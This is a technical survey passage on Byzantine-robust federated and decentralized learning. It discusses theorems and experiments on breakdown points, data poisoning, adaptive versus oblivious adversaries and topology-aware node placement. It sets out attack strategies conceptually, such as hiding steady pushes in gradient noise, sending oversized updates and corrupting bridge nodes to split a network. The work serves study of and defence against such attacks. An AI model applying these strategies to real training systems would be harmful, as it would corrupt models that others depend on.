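where G² is a cap on the disagreement that Karimireddy and colleagues call ζ², L measures how quickly the gradients can change, and D is how far the starting loss lies above the lowest possible loss. The part with T fades as training continues, while 4κG² remains. For 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean's proven κ makes the remaining part about 10.7G².

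A fixed cap on disagreement is unrealistic even for simple regression. If one worker's gradient equals the parameter θ and another's is always 0, the gap between them grows without limit as θ grows. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the disagreement grow with the overall gradient:

average over honest i of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖².

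Here Lᵢ is worker i's loss and L is the honest workers' average loss. G² limits the disagreement where the gradient of L is zero, and B sets how fast the disagreement may grow as that gradient gets larger.

This changes the breakdown point, which is the share of Byzantine workers at which no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error. Earlier theory put it at one half. Allouah and colleagues prove that it is

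1/(2 + B²),

which gives one third when B = 1 and one sixth when B = 2. With 20 workers, a guarantee is possible against at most 9 Byzantine workers if B = 0, 6 if B = 1 and 3 if B = 2.

The proof uses three groups of workers. One group of f workers has losses minimized at a distant point z, another group of f has losses minimized at 0, and the rest have losses that are also minimized at 0 but rise only very slowly away from it. The best model can lie close to z if the second group is Byzantine, but it is at 0 if the first group is. The server receives the same messages in both cases. A larger B allows the third group's losses to be flatter, and beyond the breakdown point z can be arbitrarily far from 0.

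Below the breakdown point, the training loss can still exceed its minimum by at least

(1/8μ) · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ measures how steeply the loss curves. With 20 workers and 3 Byzantine ones, the fraction at the end is 0.21 if B = 0 and 1.5 if B = 2. The floor is therefore seven times higher although the attacker controls no more workers.

The proven guarantees are further from this limit than the matching formulas suggest. Allouah and colleagues' upper bound requires κB² < 1. If B = 1, the proven values of κ for the median and Krum are never small enough. The trimmed mean's value is small enough for 2 Byzantine workers out of 20 but not for 3. These bounds therefore guarantee a limited error with 2 Byzantine workers, rule out any guarantee with 7, and leave 3 to 6 open.

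An experiment by Allouah and colleagues supports the idea that heterogeneity lowers the breakdown point. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients. The researchers tried four rules, each applied after mixing, and training failed with all four once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

The floor can disappear if the model is flexible enough to fit every honest worker's data perfectly, because all the honest gradients then reach zero at the same parameters and G = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that in this case training can reach a point where the gradient is zero despite the Byzantine workers, provided that B² is less than 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. They think large models are usually flexible enough. This seems doubtful when honest workers' data contradict each other, as when two people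 type different words after the same phrase, because no single prediction can fit both.

Heterogeneity can also make robust rules harmful when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier using 20 honest workers with different data, in which some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%, because the robust rules discarded the updates from workers with rare digits. Bucketing, which averages the updates in random pairs before applying the rule, raised Krum to 93.27% and the median to 95.59%. However, one Byzantine worker corrupts its pair's average, so the share of bad inputs can double. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random pairings, whereas that of nearest neighbour mixing does not depend on random choices.

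### Small corruptions that add up over rounds

A rule can keep the damage small in each round and still let it build up over many rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that this happens with any rule that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. In the paper's setting, the workers all have the same kind of data, but each computes its gradient on a random batch, so honest updates are noisy. The Byzantine workers can see the honest workers' computations and hide a small push inside this noise. The push builds up because it points the same way every round, while the honest noise changes direction and tends to cancel out.

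On some strongly convex problems, the resulting error is at least a constant times δσ²/μ after any number of rounds, where σ² is the noise variance. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers for t rounds, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone. If the new gradient has a weight of one tenth, the running average covers roughly the last ten rounds and reduces the variance of the honest noise about tenfold. It does not reduce a steady push, which therefore becomes easier to detect. Combined with a suitable robust rule, this makes the bound on the average squared gradient shrink towards zero, in proportion to

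√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ)).

With 100 workers, 1/n + δ rises from 0.01 when none are Byzantine to 0.11 when 10% are. Ignoring constants, training then needs about eleven times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

Momentum works only if the same workers are Byzantine throughout training. If the attacker can control a different set in each round, a worker's past updates are no guide to its next one, and the impossibility result applies to every algorithm. Honest workers also need past updates to average. Phones that the server picks only once have none, so momentum offers little protection in the largest federated systems.

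### When the server misjudges the number of Byzantine workers

Krum and the trimmed mean need a value for f, which the server usually has to guess. Chen, Zhang and Huang analyse what happens when the guess, f̂, is wrong.

If the server underestimates the number of malicious workers, the attacker can do unlimited damage. Suppose the server trims 4 values from each end of a list of 20, but 5 workers send −1,000,000. One of the false values survives among the 12 that the server averages, and the result is about −83,000. Larger false values would shift the average further.

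A guess that is too high costs accuracy, but the loss is limited. If a rule can withstand f̂ Byzantine workers and there are actually f, its κ cannot be lower than

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With 20 workers of whom 4 are Byzantine, this limit is 0.33 if the server guesses the number of Byzantine workers correctly and 1.29 if it guesses 9. Even when all the workers are honest, the limit is 0.25 for a guess of 4 and 0.82 for a guess of 9. Chen, Zhang and Huang also construct a rule that combines Krum with mixing and comes within a factor of 84 of the limit. They show that training involves the same trade-off.

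The median has no setting for f, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because it always trims as much as possible. For 20 workers it averages the middle two values, exactly as a trimmed mean with f̂ = 9 would, so it loses the same accuracy when everyone is honest.

A server should therefore overestimate f rather than underestimate it. If it picks new workers each round, the margin it needs depends partly on chance, because the limit on f has to hold within each round. Suppose 10% of a large population of phones are Byzantine and the server picks 50 at random. It will get 5 Byzantine phones on average, but in about nine rounds out of 1,000 it will get more than 10, and a server that prepares for only 10 would be exposed in those rounds.

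### What the guarantees leave out

Many of these theorems give only the form of a bound and omit the constants, which can be enormous. Karimireddy and colleagues do state the constant for their rule, centred clipping, in which the server starts from an estimate of the average, limits how far each update can lie from it, and then averages. If the fraction δ of workers that are Byzantine is at most 0.1, the squared error after enough repetitions is at most about 4,000δ times the typical squared distance between two honest updates. At δ = 0.1 that is a factor of 400. They did not try to make the constant small, and the rule did much better in their experiments, but the bound is too loose to reassure anyone deciding whether to deploy the rule.

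Allouah and colleagues compared their bound with measured losses in a regression task. Once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the bound was higher than the loss of the untrained model. The measured losses were much lower than the bound but followed a similar curve, so the theory predicted the growth of the damage better than its size.

For neural networks, the guarantees usually limit the size of the gradient of the honest workers' training loss. A small gradient means the loss is nearly flat around the current model, which may be a good solution, a poor one or a saddle point. It does not show how accurate the model is on new data. An attack could in principle steer training to a worse flat point than it would otherwise have reached, without violating the guarantee.

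The guarantees do not rule out backdoors either. If the honest workers' data contain no inputs with the backdoor's trigger, the model's training loss on that data can be as low with the backdoor as without it. Karimireddy and colleagues set targeted attacks aside and study only overall performance, as do Chen, Zhang and Huang.

Finally, all the theorems assume that the attacker controls no more than f workers. An attacker may be able to exceed that limit with a Sybil attack, in which one machine pretends to be many workers. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. Registration is easy for twenty hospitals but much harder for an app that anyone can install.

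## Theorems that compare informed and uninformed attackers

Knowing more cannot reduce the damage an attacker's best attack would do, but it may increase the damage a lot, a little or not at all. Statisticians have studied the size of this increase when an attacker corrupts part of a single data set. For some tasks, they can prove how much the attacker gains by seeing the honest data first.

### Corrupting data before or after seeing them

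*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) defines two adversaries that can each corrupt a share ε of the data. The adaptive adversary sees all n points the learner has drawn from the true distribution, then replaces up to εn of them with any points it chooses. The oblivious adversary acts before the learner draws its sample. It replaces the true distribution with another, in which the probability of any event differs by at most ε, and the learner draws its n points from that one.

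*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) lets the oblivious adversary know the algorithm and the distribution of the honest data, so it lacks only the particular sample drawn. Comparing the two adversaries therefore measures the value of knowing that sample.

Both adversaries have counterparts in training. An attacker who fills a hospital's database with false records before training starts is oblivious if they know what such records usually look like but have not seen the other hospitals' data. A Byzantine worker that reads the honest updates in a round before sending its own is adaptive. Other attackers fall in between. In the malicious noise model, points arrive one at a time and the adversary knows only the earlier ones, much as a worker may know about past rounds but not the current one.

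These definitions can also hide a difference in capability. Under malicious noise, coin tosses decide which points the adversary can corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that under nasty noise, the adversary chooses them. An adversary who chooses after seeing the sample can remove the most informative honest points. An attacker who has compromised a fixed set of workers cannot do this, however much it knows.

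### When seeing the sample makes no difference

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which seeing the sample makes a large difference. An algorithm counts the heads in a series of fair coin tosses and answers yes if the number is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, it answers yes about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary that can corrupt 1% of the tosses can make the coin slightly unfair, but the count still has a standard deviation of about 50, so the chance of a yes stays near 1%. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and change at most 50 tosses to reach a multiple of 100, so it gets a yes every time.

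Few useful algorithms are this fragile. Many are statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, such as the share of records with a certain property. Blanc and colleagues prove that these algorithms, unmodified, behave about the same against both adversaries. This is easy to see for a single average, because changing 1% of the records moves a share by at most one percentage point, whether or not the adversary looks at them first. An algorithm may ask for many averages, but the proof reduces them to a single representative one. As far as Blanc and colleagues knew, every algorithm already proved robust to adversarial corruption could be written as a statistical query algorithm.

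### Random subsampling and its price

Random subsampling can protect other algorithms. The learner collects more data than it needs. After the adversary has corrupted some of the data, the learner runs the algorithm on a random subset. Suppose the coin-counting algorithm collects a million tosses and uses 10,000 of them. The adversary can now change 10,000 tosses, but without knowing which ones the algorithm will use. Whatever it does, the number of heads in the subset still has a standard deviation of about 50, and the chance of a yes returns to about 1%.

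Blanc and colleagues proved that subsampling works for any algorithm if the adversary can only add points. The result covers a method for selecting relevant variables based on the Lasso. That method often failed against an adaptive adversary but succeeded against an oblivious one. Blanc and Valiant extended the result to other kinds of corruption, including deleted points and false labels.

Their result is surprising because an adaptive adversary can create patterns that no single oblivious corruption can. If it can change half of the tosses of a fair coin, it can make every toss match whichever side came up more often. The learner then sees all heads in some samples and all tails in others, which no single distribution of independent tosses would produce. However, an oblivious adversary could get the same effect by choosing at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always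 lands tails. Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, some random mixture of oblivious corruptions closely approximates any adaptive one. At least one corruption in the mixture must do as much harm as the mixture's average, so an oblivious adversary can do nearly as much harm as an adaptive one.

To run an algorithm that uses n points, the learner has to collect a number of the order of

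n⁴ (ln c)² / τ⁴,

where c is the number of values that each point could have after the attack, and τ is the largest difference that the learner will accept between the two adversaries' chances of success. If the adversary can only delete points, c is 2, because each point either stays or goes. With n = 100 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 480 billion points, ignoring its constant.

That many points are enough, but fewer might also be enough. Blanc and Valiant show that some tasks need far more data against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one. One such task is to estimate how many different values a distribution can take, when all of them are equally likely and there are at most M. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √M points are enough if an oblivious adversary deletes data, but M are needed if an adaptive one does. If M is a million, the number rises from 1,000 to a million.

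*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves that, when data can take infinitely many values, some classes of distributions are learnable if an oblivious adversary adds points, but not from any finite number of samples if an adaptive one does.

Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping data private adds little robustness, because a learner can get similar protection by collecting more data. This is true if "equivalent" allows for a polynomial increase in sample size, as it does in their paper, but it doesn't help a learner that cannot get more data. The result is least useful when each point is a worker's update. An update with a million 32-bit parameters has so many possible values that ln c is about 22 million, and a server that works with 20 hospitals cannot recruit billions more. The theorem also assumes that all honest points come independently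 from one distribution and that the attack happens once. In distributed learning, the workers' data often differ and the same attacker can return every round.

### A proven gap in mean testing

Canonne and colleagues found a gap between the two adversaries in a standard statistical problem. The learner receives points in d dimensions from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and has to decide whether its centre is at zero or at least a distance r away. Without corruption, this takes about √d/r² points. If the adversary corrupts a share ε of the points, the learner needs

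max(√d/r², dε²/r⁴) points against an adaptive adversary, and

max(√d/r², dε³/r⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/r^(8/3), dε/r²)) against an oblivious one.

These formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The table applies them to r = 0.1 and ε = 1%.

| Dimensions | No corruption | Oblivious | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 215,000 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 million | 4.6 million | 100 million |

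The adaptive adversary is stronger because it can align its false points with the honest ones. The learner estimates the centre from the sum of all the points, so an adversary who has seen the honest points can push directly along their sum or against it. An oblivious adversary has to choose a direction before the honest points exist, and two unrelated directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In d dimensions, the correlation between its false sum and the honest sum is typically about 1/√d, or 0.001 when d is one million, whereas an adaptive adversary can raise it to 1.

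Canonne and colleagues also checked whether the adaptive adversary's advantage came from its ability to choose which honest points to replace, which the oblivious adversary lacks. The advantage remained even when the adaptive adversary could only add points. In this problem, therefore, knowing the honest sample helps the attacker even without that ability, and they suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning.

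There are two reasons to doubt that this gap matters much in distributed learning. The first is that it seems to disappear if the learner has limited computing power. The method that needs fewer points against an oblivious adversary includes a step that takes impractically long. Canonne and colleagues prove that a large class of efficient algorithms needs dε²/r⁴ points even against an oblivious adversary. They also give a fast algorithm that needs about the same number against an adaptive one, so a learner limited to such algorithms gains little from hiding its data.

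The other reason is that an aggregation rule has to estimate the average honest update rather than decide whether that average is zero. The learner needs about d/r² points to estimate the centre of a Gaussian distribution to within r, whichever adversary it faces. Canonne and colleagues report that the same seems to hold for several other estimation problems, including linear regression. These results don't cover constant factors, but they suggest that an attacker trying to corrupt the average gains less from seeing the honest draws than the table might imply.

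### Random choices as the defender's secret

Subsampling works only if the attacker has to act before the learner picks the subset. If the attacker in the coin example knew which 10,000 tosses the algorithm would use, it could adjust the number of heads among them and make the algorithm answer yes every time. Chen, Su and Xu give their attacker this kind of knowledge.

The method of Canonne and colleagues for oblivious adversaries also depends on a random choice. It randomly splits the sample into two parts, uses one to find suspicious directions, and removes points from the other that lie unusually far along them. If it used the same part for both steps, the false points would influence which honest points survived, and the learner would lose the benefit of the adversary's ignorance. An adversary who knew the split in advance could put its false points only in the part that the learner doesn't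 search for suspicious directions.

Like a cipher key, these random choices are easy to replace, and old ones can leak without harm because the attacker has already acted. But while a key can keep an enemy out altogether, random selection doesn't remove corrupt data. If 10% of the updates are false, a random selection will contain 10% false updates on average. Keeping the choices secret stops the attacker from tailoring the false data to the exact points that the learner uses.

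Many guarantees in distributed learning don't require the defender to keep random choices secret. These include the guarantees for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which involve no random choices. Bucketing, however, pairs workers at random. An attacker who knew the pairings for future rounds might be able to steer the model towards parameters at which those pairings work badly.

### Poisoned data against arbitrary updates

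Another group of theorems compares Byzantine workers, who can send anything, with attackers who can only corrupt data. These attackers differ mainly in capability, but often also in what they know.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* concerns personalised federated learning, in which each user has their own model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared global model. One user wants to move the global model to a target. The paper proves that if the user can do this by sending false gradients, there is a false data set that brings the model as close to the target as the user likes. The reverse also holds.

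The theorem requires convex losses, a constant step size, and false gradients that converge to a fixed value. It also requires that any user who supplies enough data ends up with the personal model they want. An attacker can exploit this last condition by working out which personal model would pull the global model to the target, then labelling enough data with that personal model for the system to learn it. In a test on handwritten digits, 2,000 false data points were enough for an effective attack on a system with 60,000 honest ones.

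Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition, but deep neural networks generally do not, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. The theory can still apply if training changes only a network's last layer. More seriously, the theory covers only systems that simply add up the users' gradients, as *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* points out, so it does not show that the two attacks are equally harmful against a robust rule.

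Although the equivalence means that both attackers can do the same harm, the one who corrupts data needs the relevant information earlier. Given everyone else's data, the theorem guarantees that a suitable false data set exists. To construct it, the attacker needs to know how strongly the honest users will pull the global model away from the target. An attacker who sends false gradients can learn this during training by comparing successive models, but one who must commit to a data set beforehand has to know it already or guess it well. The paper's own method of building false data starts from the gradient on which a gradient attack settled.

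Farhadkhani and colleagues do cover robust rules when they show that the best defences against Byzantine workers are, up to constant factors, also the best against data poisoning. For losses that meet a condition weaker than strong convexity, they prove that f poisoned workers out of n can force an excess training loss of the order of

(f/n) · ζ²/μ,

where ζ² and μ stand, as before, for the honest workers' disagreement and the steepness of the loss. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of the same order against Byzantine workers.

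The lower bound also implies that an attacker who knows roughly what honest data look like can force an error of the same order as a Byzantine attacker who sees every update. The proof relies on the same ambiguity as the earlier example in which 16 workers send 0 and 4 send 1. The poisoned workers don't react to anything during training, and in one of the two cases they copy the majority's data.

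However, the two bounds have very different constants. With 20 workers, 4 of them corrupt, the proof shows that poisoning can force an error of at least 0.06ζ²/μ, while the guarantee against Byzantine workers limits the error to 12ζ²/μ after long training. Both results would still hold if knowledge increased the damage many times over. The theorem also assumes that honest workers draw new data at every step, and it does not cover backdoors or other targeted attacks.

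### Why Byzantine workers do more harm on new data

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* derives its gap between the two attacks from stability, which measures how much replacing one honest training record can change the model's loss. A model that depends heavily on individual records may do well on its training data but worse on new data.

With n workers, of whom f are corrupt, the rule in the paper averages the n − f updates that vary least among themselves. Data poisoning adds instability of the order of f/(n − f). Byzantine workers can add at least √(f/(n − 2f)), up to a constant, when they make up a third or more of the workers. For 15 workers, 7 of them corrupt, these expressions are about 0.9 and 2.6. The paper also constructs a learning problem in which the error on new data is proportional to the instability, so the two attacks differ in that error too. In a simulation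 of that problem with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst data poisoning for every number of corrupt workers from 1 to 7. For fewer than 5 corrupt workers, no one has proved that the gap is more than a constant factor.

The Byzantine workers in the proof have two advantages over a data poisoner. They can send updates larger than any data set could produce, which drag the model in one direction. They also watch all the messages and, as soon as one honest record changes, switch to values so large that the rule discards them, and the model then moves the other way. A data poisoner's updates must come from real gradients, and it chooses its data before training. The theorem therefore compares attackers that differ in both capability and knowledge.

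Suppose the corrupt workers saw everything and could react immediately, but could not send an update longer than C, the maximum length that any data could produce. The server averages updates of at most that length, so replacing one honest record can shift the result by at most 2C in each round. If f of the n workers are corrupt, the corresponding bound for ordinary data poisoning is f/(n − f) times 2C, plus a small term for the changed record. When at least a third of the workers are corrupt, the data-poisoning bound is at least half of 2C, so full knowledge and instant reactions could at most double the bound.

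The proven gap can be much larger than that. With 10,001 workers, 5,000 of them Byzantine, the paper's formula gives a ratio of about 71, ignoring constants. Most of a gap this large must come from the attacker's freedom to send oversized updates, which is a capability. The paper suggests removing this freedom with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let each worker prove that its update came from data it had committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A worker could still commit to false data, so the server would also need a robust rule.

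## Attackers who know the network

Without a server, a false message spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so the harm it does depends partly on where it starts. Zhang and Zhu assume an attacker who knows the full network topology, and they conclude from their experiments that topology "plays an important role" in the learner's security. They don't test whether the attacker's knowledge of the topology matters, but their model and results provide some evidence.

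### A game over altered training points

In Zhang and Zhu's model, each of V nodes has its own labelled points. A point is a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1. Node v looks for a boundary, which consists of weights wᵥ and a constant bᵥ, and gives a new point the label +1 if wᵥ·x + bᵥ is positive. The nodes together minimize

½ Σᵥ ‖wᵥ‖² + V·Cₗ Σᵥ Σₙ max(0, 1 − yᵥₙ(wᵥ·xᵥₙ + bᵥ)),

on the condition that neighbours end up with the same weights and constant. The first part favours a wide gap between the classes, the second penalizes errors and near misses, and the setting Cₗ balances the two.

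The attacker holds Vₐ of the nodes. On those nodes it can replace each point x with x − δ, as long as the squared lengths of the shifts at a node add up to no more than a budget, C_δ. It maximizes the learner's own objective minus a small cost, Cₐ, for every coordinate it changes. The learner's choices do not affect the cost, so subtracting it from the learner's objective as well makes no difference to what the learner should do. The contest then becomes a zero-sum game:

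min over (w, b), max over δ, of [learner's objective on the altered data − Cₐ · (coordinates changed)].

The solution is a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. To find it, Zhang and Zhu combine all the shifts at a node into one vector δᵥ, which affects the learner only through the term VₐCₗ wᵥ·δᵥ. They also replace the count of changed coordinates with the total size of the changes. They prove that the simplified game has a saddle point, though perhaps more than one, and that it does not matter which side moves first.

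In the simplified game, if δᵥ can be at most √C_δ long, the largest possible value of wᵥ·δᵥ is √C_δ·‖wᵥ‖, which the attacker reaches by pointing the shift along the weights. Apart from the cost of changes, the attack therefore works like an extra penalty on large weights. A big enough budget pushes the weights towards zero, and a classifier whose weights are all zero gives every input the same label.

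In each round of the algorithm, every compromised node first computes the δᵥ that does the most harm given its current boundary. Every node then computes a new boundary from its data, the shift and its neighbours' last boundaries, and sends it to them. Where neighbours still disagree, the algorithm increases the pressure on them to agree. Zhang and Zhu argue that this process converges to the saddle point for any data and any connected network.

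The learner in this algorithm has more information than a real one would. A compromised node's update uses the original data and the attacker's shift as separate inputs, along with the number of compromised nodes. A real learner would see only the altered points, and if it still had the originals, it could train on them. The saddle point is therefore a prediction about two well-informed players. A group of hospitals could not run the algorithm in this form as a defence.

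The attacker uses hardly any of its knowledge. To choose δᵥ, it needs the boundary at node v, the setting Cₗ, its own budget and costs, and the number of nodes it holds. The formula contains neither the other nodes' data nor the links between them. A partial-knowledge attacker that held the same nodes could therefore carry out the same attack, step by step. Full knowledge would matter more if the attacker had to commit to its changes before training began.

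### What the attack did to different networks

The first experiment used three nodes, all linked to each other, with 80 training points each. The points came from two overlapping clouds, centred on (1, 1) and (3, 3), about 2.8 units apart. The attacker controlled all three nodes and had a total budget of 7,500, or 2,500 per node. If it divided a node's budget equally among the 80 points, it could move each point √(2,500/80) ≈ 5.6 units, twice the distance between the centres. Both the distributed learner and a centralized one failed to separate the classes, which is unsurprising because the attacker could move either class past the other.

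However, Zhang and Zhu's proof that they can combine the shifts into one vector requires a tighter limit. The lengths of the shifts at each node can add up to at most √C_δ, which is 50 units, or an average of about 0.6 units for each of the 80 points. The attacker could still move a single point by all 50 units.

Zhang and Zhu then compared networks in which the attacker controlled every node. Each network had the same 180 training points in total. The table shows the share of test points the learner misclassified.

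| Data | No attack | Centralized | 3 nodes, all linked | 6 nodes, two links each | 6 nodes, all linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 8.4% | 41.74% | 42.15% | 44.20% | 43.59% |
| Handwritten 2s and 9s | 15% | 44.32% | 45.26% | 46.85% | 46.34% |

On the synthetic points, the attack added more than 33 percentage points to the error, while the choice of network changed it by about 2. With six nodes, linking every pair lowered the error by only 0.6 points. The differences between networks may be small because the attack left little room for them: guessing would give an error of about 50%. (On a set of spam emails the gap was wider, with errors of 37.09% for the centralized learner and 45.71% for six fully linked nodes.)

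Part of the difference between large and small networks may also come from the attacker's capability. Zhang and Zhu kept the sum of the nodes' budgets at 100,000 for the synthetic points, to give the attacker the same ability in every network. But under the tighter limit in their proof, the attacker can shift points by √100,000 ≈ 316 units in total with one node. With six nodes, it can shift them by 129 units at each node, or 775 in total, which is almost two and a half times as far.

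Topology mattered more when the attacker controlled a single node. Zhang and Zhu compared two networks of six nodes with five links each. The first was a star, in which a hub was linked to five nodes that had no other neighbours. The second was a line, which they call balanced because its nodes have similar numbers of neighbours.

| Data | No attack | Star, hub | Star, outer node | Line, inner node | Line, end node |
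|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 8.5% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 28.1% |
| Spam emails | 16.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 36.6% |
| Handwritten 2s and 9s | 13.8% | 46.7% | 41.9% | 43.4% | 33.5% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains from knowing the network's layout. An attacker that knows the star's layout and can choose which node to corrupt will choose the hub. One that picks at random will corrupt the hub one time in six. On the synthetic data, the average error under a random pick would be (43.4 + 5 × 35.5)/6 ≈ 36.8%, so knowing the layout adds 6.7 percentage points. It adds about 3 points on the spam data and 4 on the digits. Corrupting even a random node raises the error on the synthetic data about 28 points above its level with no attack.

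The attacker's budget in these tests was very large. On the synthetic points, C_δ was 100 million, enough to move each of a node's 40 points by almost 1,600 units. A modest budget might give quite different values for the map, since the attacker would then depend more on the rest of the network to spread the damage.

In other experiments, the error rose quickly when an attack began and fell back slowly after it stopped, but the start time hardly affected the final error. Increasing the data on the compromised node from 50 points to 100 cut the error on digits from 36.1% to 31.5%. In their 2017 companion paper, Zhang and Zhu recommend extra training data as a defence, along with balanced networks with few nodes and many links, and checks that let nodes reject implausible updates. None of this advice depends on whether the attacker knows the network.

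### A small network with one bridge

A six-node network is enough to compare how much an attacker gains from knowing the network's layout with how much it gains from controlling one more node. The nodes form two triangles, joined by a single link, the bridge, between one node of each triangle. Every honest node's own data suggest the answer 0. In each round, an honest node sets its value to the average of that answer and its neighbours' latest values, while a compromised node always sends 1. The values eventually settle, and the damage is their average over the honest nodes.

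If the attacker holds one end of the bridge, the other two nodes in its triangle settle at 1/2, the far end of the bridge at 1/3, and the last two nodes at 1/6, for an average of 0.33. An attacker at any of the four outer corners achieves an average of only 0.23.

| Nodes the attacker holds | Average damage |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 0.26 |
| One end of the bridge | 0.33 |
| Two, chosen at random | 0.43 |
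| Both ends of the bridge | 0.50 |
| One end of the bridge and a corner of the other triangle | 0.55 |

An attacker who knows the network's layout can do about a quarter more damage with one compromised node than an attacker who chooses the node blindly. Compromising a second node increases the damage by nearly two thirds, even if the attacker chooses both nodes blindly. The two best-connected nodes are not the most damaging pair, because the bridge between them would carry false messages only from one compromised node to the other.

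The map matters here because the compromised node keeps sending the same false value. Suppose instead that it lies only about its starting value and then follows the rules, that honest nodes no longer return to their own data, and that neighbours always give each other's values the same weight. The sum of all six values then stays the same from round to round. If the compromised node starts at 1 and the others at 0, all six end up at 1/6, and the compromised node's position affects only how quickly they get there. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) analyses a related system, in which nodes combine rankings and errors enter through their starting values. Its breakdown proof bounds the damage using the share of corrupt nodes, b/N.

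### Choosing which nodes to corrupt

Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled test of the value of a map of the network, in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*. They fixed the number of compromised nodes and the strength of the attack, and varied only how the attacker chose its nodes. One attacker chose at random, which requires no map. A second chose the most central nodes, meaning those with many well-connected neighbours. A third spread its nodes as far apart as possible, and a fourth started from that arrangement and sometimes moved a node to a more central neighbour. The compromised nodes trained on altered pictures of clothing and ignored everything their neighbours sent.

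In one set of networks, the researchers scattered 25 nodes over a square, linked those close to each other, and compromised five. When all nodes had similar data, choosing the five at random reduced the honest nodes' final accuracy to 21.4%. Spreading them out reduced it to 20.6%, and spreading them out with moves towards the centre reduced it to 19.9%. Using the map therefore lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points more than choosing at random. Compromising the most central nodes left accuracy at 34.3%, so this use of the map did much less harm than a random choice. Central nodes often lie close together and influence the same neighbours, as the two ends of the bridge do in the small example.

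Knowing the network helped attackers more during training than at the end, because well-placed nodes did their damage sooner. When Piaseczny and colleagues added up the accuracy lost over all rounds, the spread-out attacks beat the random one by 17.2% in the sparsest of these networks and by 21.8% in the densest, but did 1.8% worse at an intermediate density.

The effect of placement also depended on the type of network. All the placements did similar harm in networks where every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link. In networks where new nodes linked mainly to well-connected ones, which creates hubs, taking over the most central nodes did the most harm when links were scarce. At medium density, choosing nodes at random did more harm than any strategy that used the map. Differences in the nodes' data also narrowed the gap between placements.

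The largest gain came with two compromised nodes out of 25, when the best placement caused 678.6% more loss than the next best. The next-best attack did about an eighth as much harm, so the percentage reflects the weakness of the alternatives as much as the strength of the best attack. The honest nodes in all these tests combined models by plain averaging. The study does not test a robust aggregation rule, which might make the attacker's position matter more or less.

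### Splitting a network at its weak links

An attacker can also try to stop the honest nodes from agreeing. Suppose the data in one triangle suggest 0 and those in the other suggest 1. An attacker at one end of the bridge can send 0 to its own triangle and 1 to the other. Each message matches the receivers' own data, so they have no reason to reject it, and the two sides never learn from each other. An attacker at a corner cannot do this, because the bridge still carries honest messages.

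*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) shows that in gossip, where neighbours repeatedly average their models, the attacker does not even have to control the link between two groups. The attackers know every honest node's data, algorithm and model, but cannot change messages between honest nodes. In one example, a single honest link connects two large groups, A and B. Within each group, every node is linked to every other. A single Byzantine node has a link to each group.

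Every node in group A holds 0. In one case, group B also holds 0, but the Byzantine node pretends to connect A to a group that holds 1. The correct average is 0. In the other case, B holds 1 and the Byzantine node imitates a group that holds 0, so the correct average is 0.5. Group A receives the same messages in both cases and must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. With 100 nodes in each group, the attacker controls only two of about 9,900 links. The attack succeeds because A cannot distinguish the attacker's link from its only honest link to B.

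He and colleagues measure an attack by the share of an honest node's averaging weight that comes from Byzantine neighbours, rather than by the number of Byzantine nodes. They call the largest such share δₘₐₓ. They use the spectral gap, γ, to measure how well the honest nodes are connected. It is 0 if the honest network is in separate pieces and 1 if every honest node is linked to every other. In plain gossip among honest nodes, each round multiplies their disagreement by at most 1 − γ.

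Their defence, ClippedGossip, limits how far any one neighbour can pull a node in a round. When δₘₐₓ is small compared with γ², it guarantees a final squared gradient of the order of

δₘₐₓ ζ²/γ²,

where ζ² again measures the disagreement between honest nodes' gradients. With a server, the corresponding floor is δζ². Poor connections can therefore multiply the effect of heterogeneity enormously. In one of their test networks, with two groups and a single link between them, γ was 0.0154, which makes 1/γ² about 4,200. Adding one random link raised γ to 0.0286 and cut the factor to about 1,200. He and colleagues recommend adding random links as a defence.

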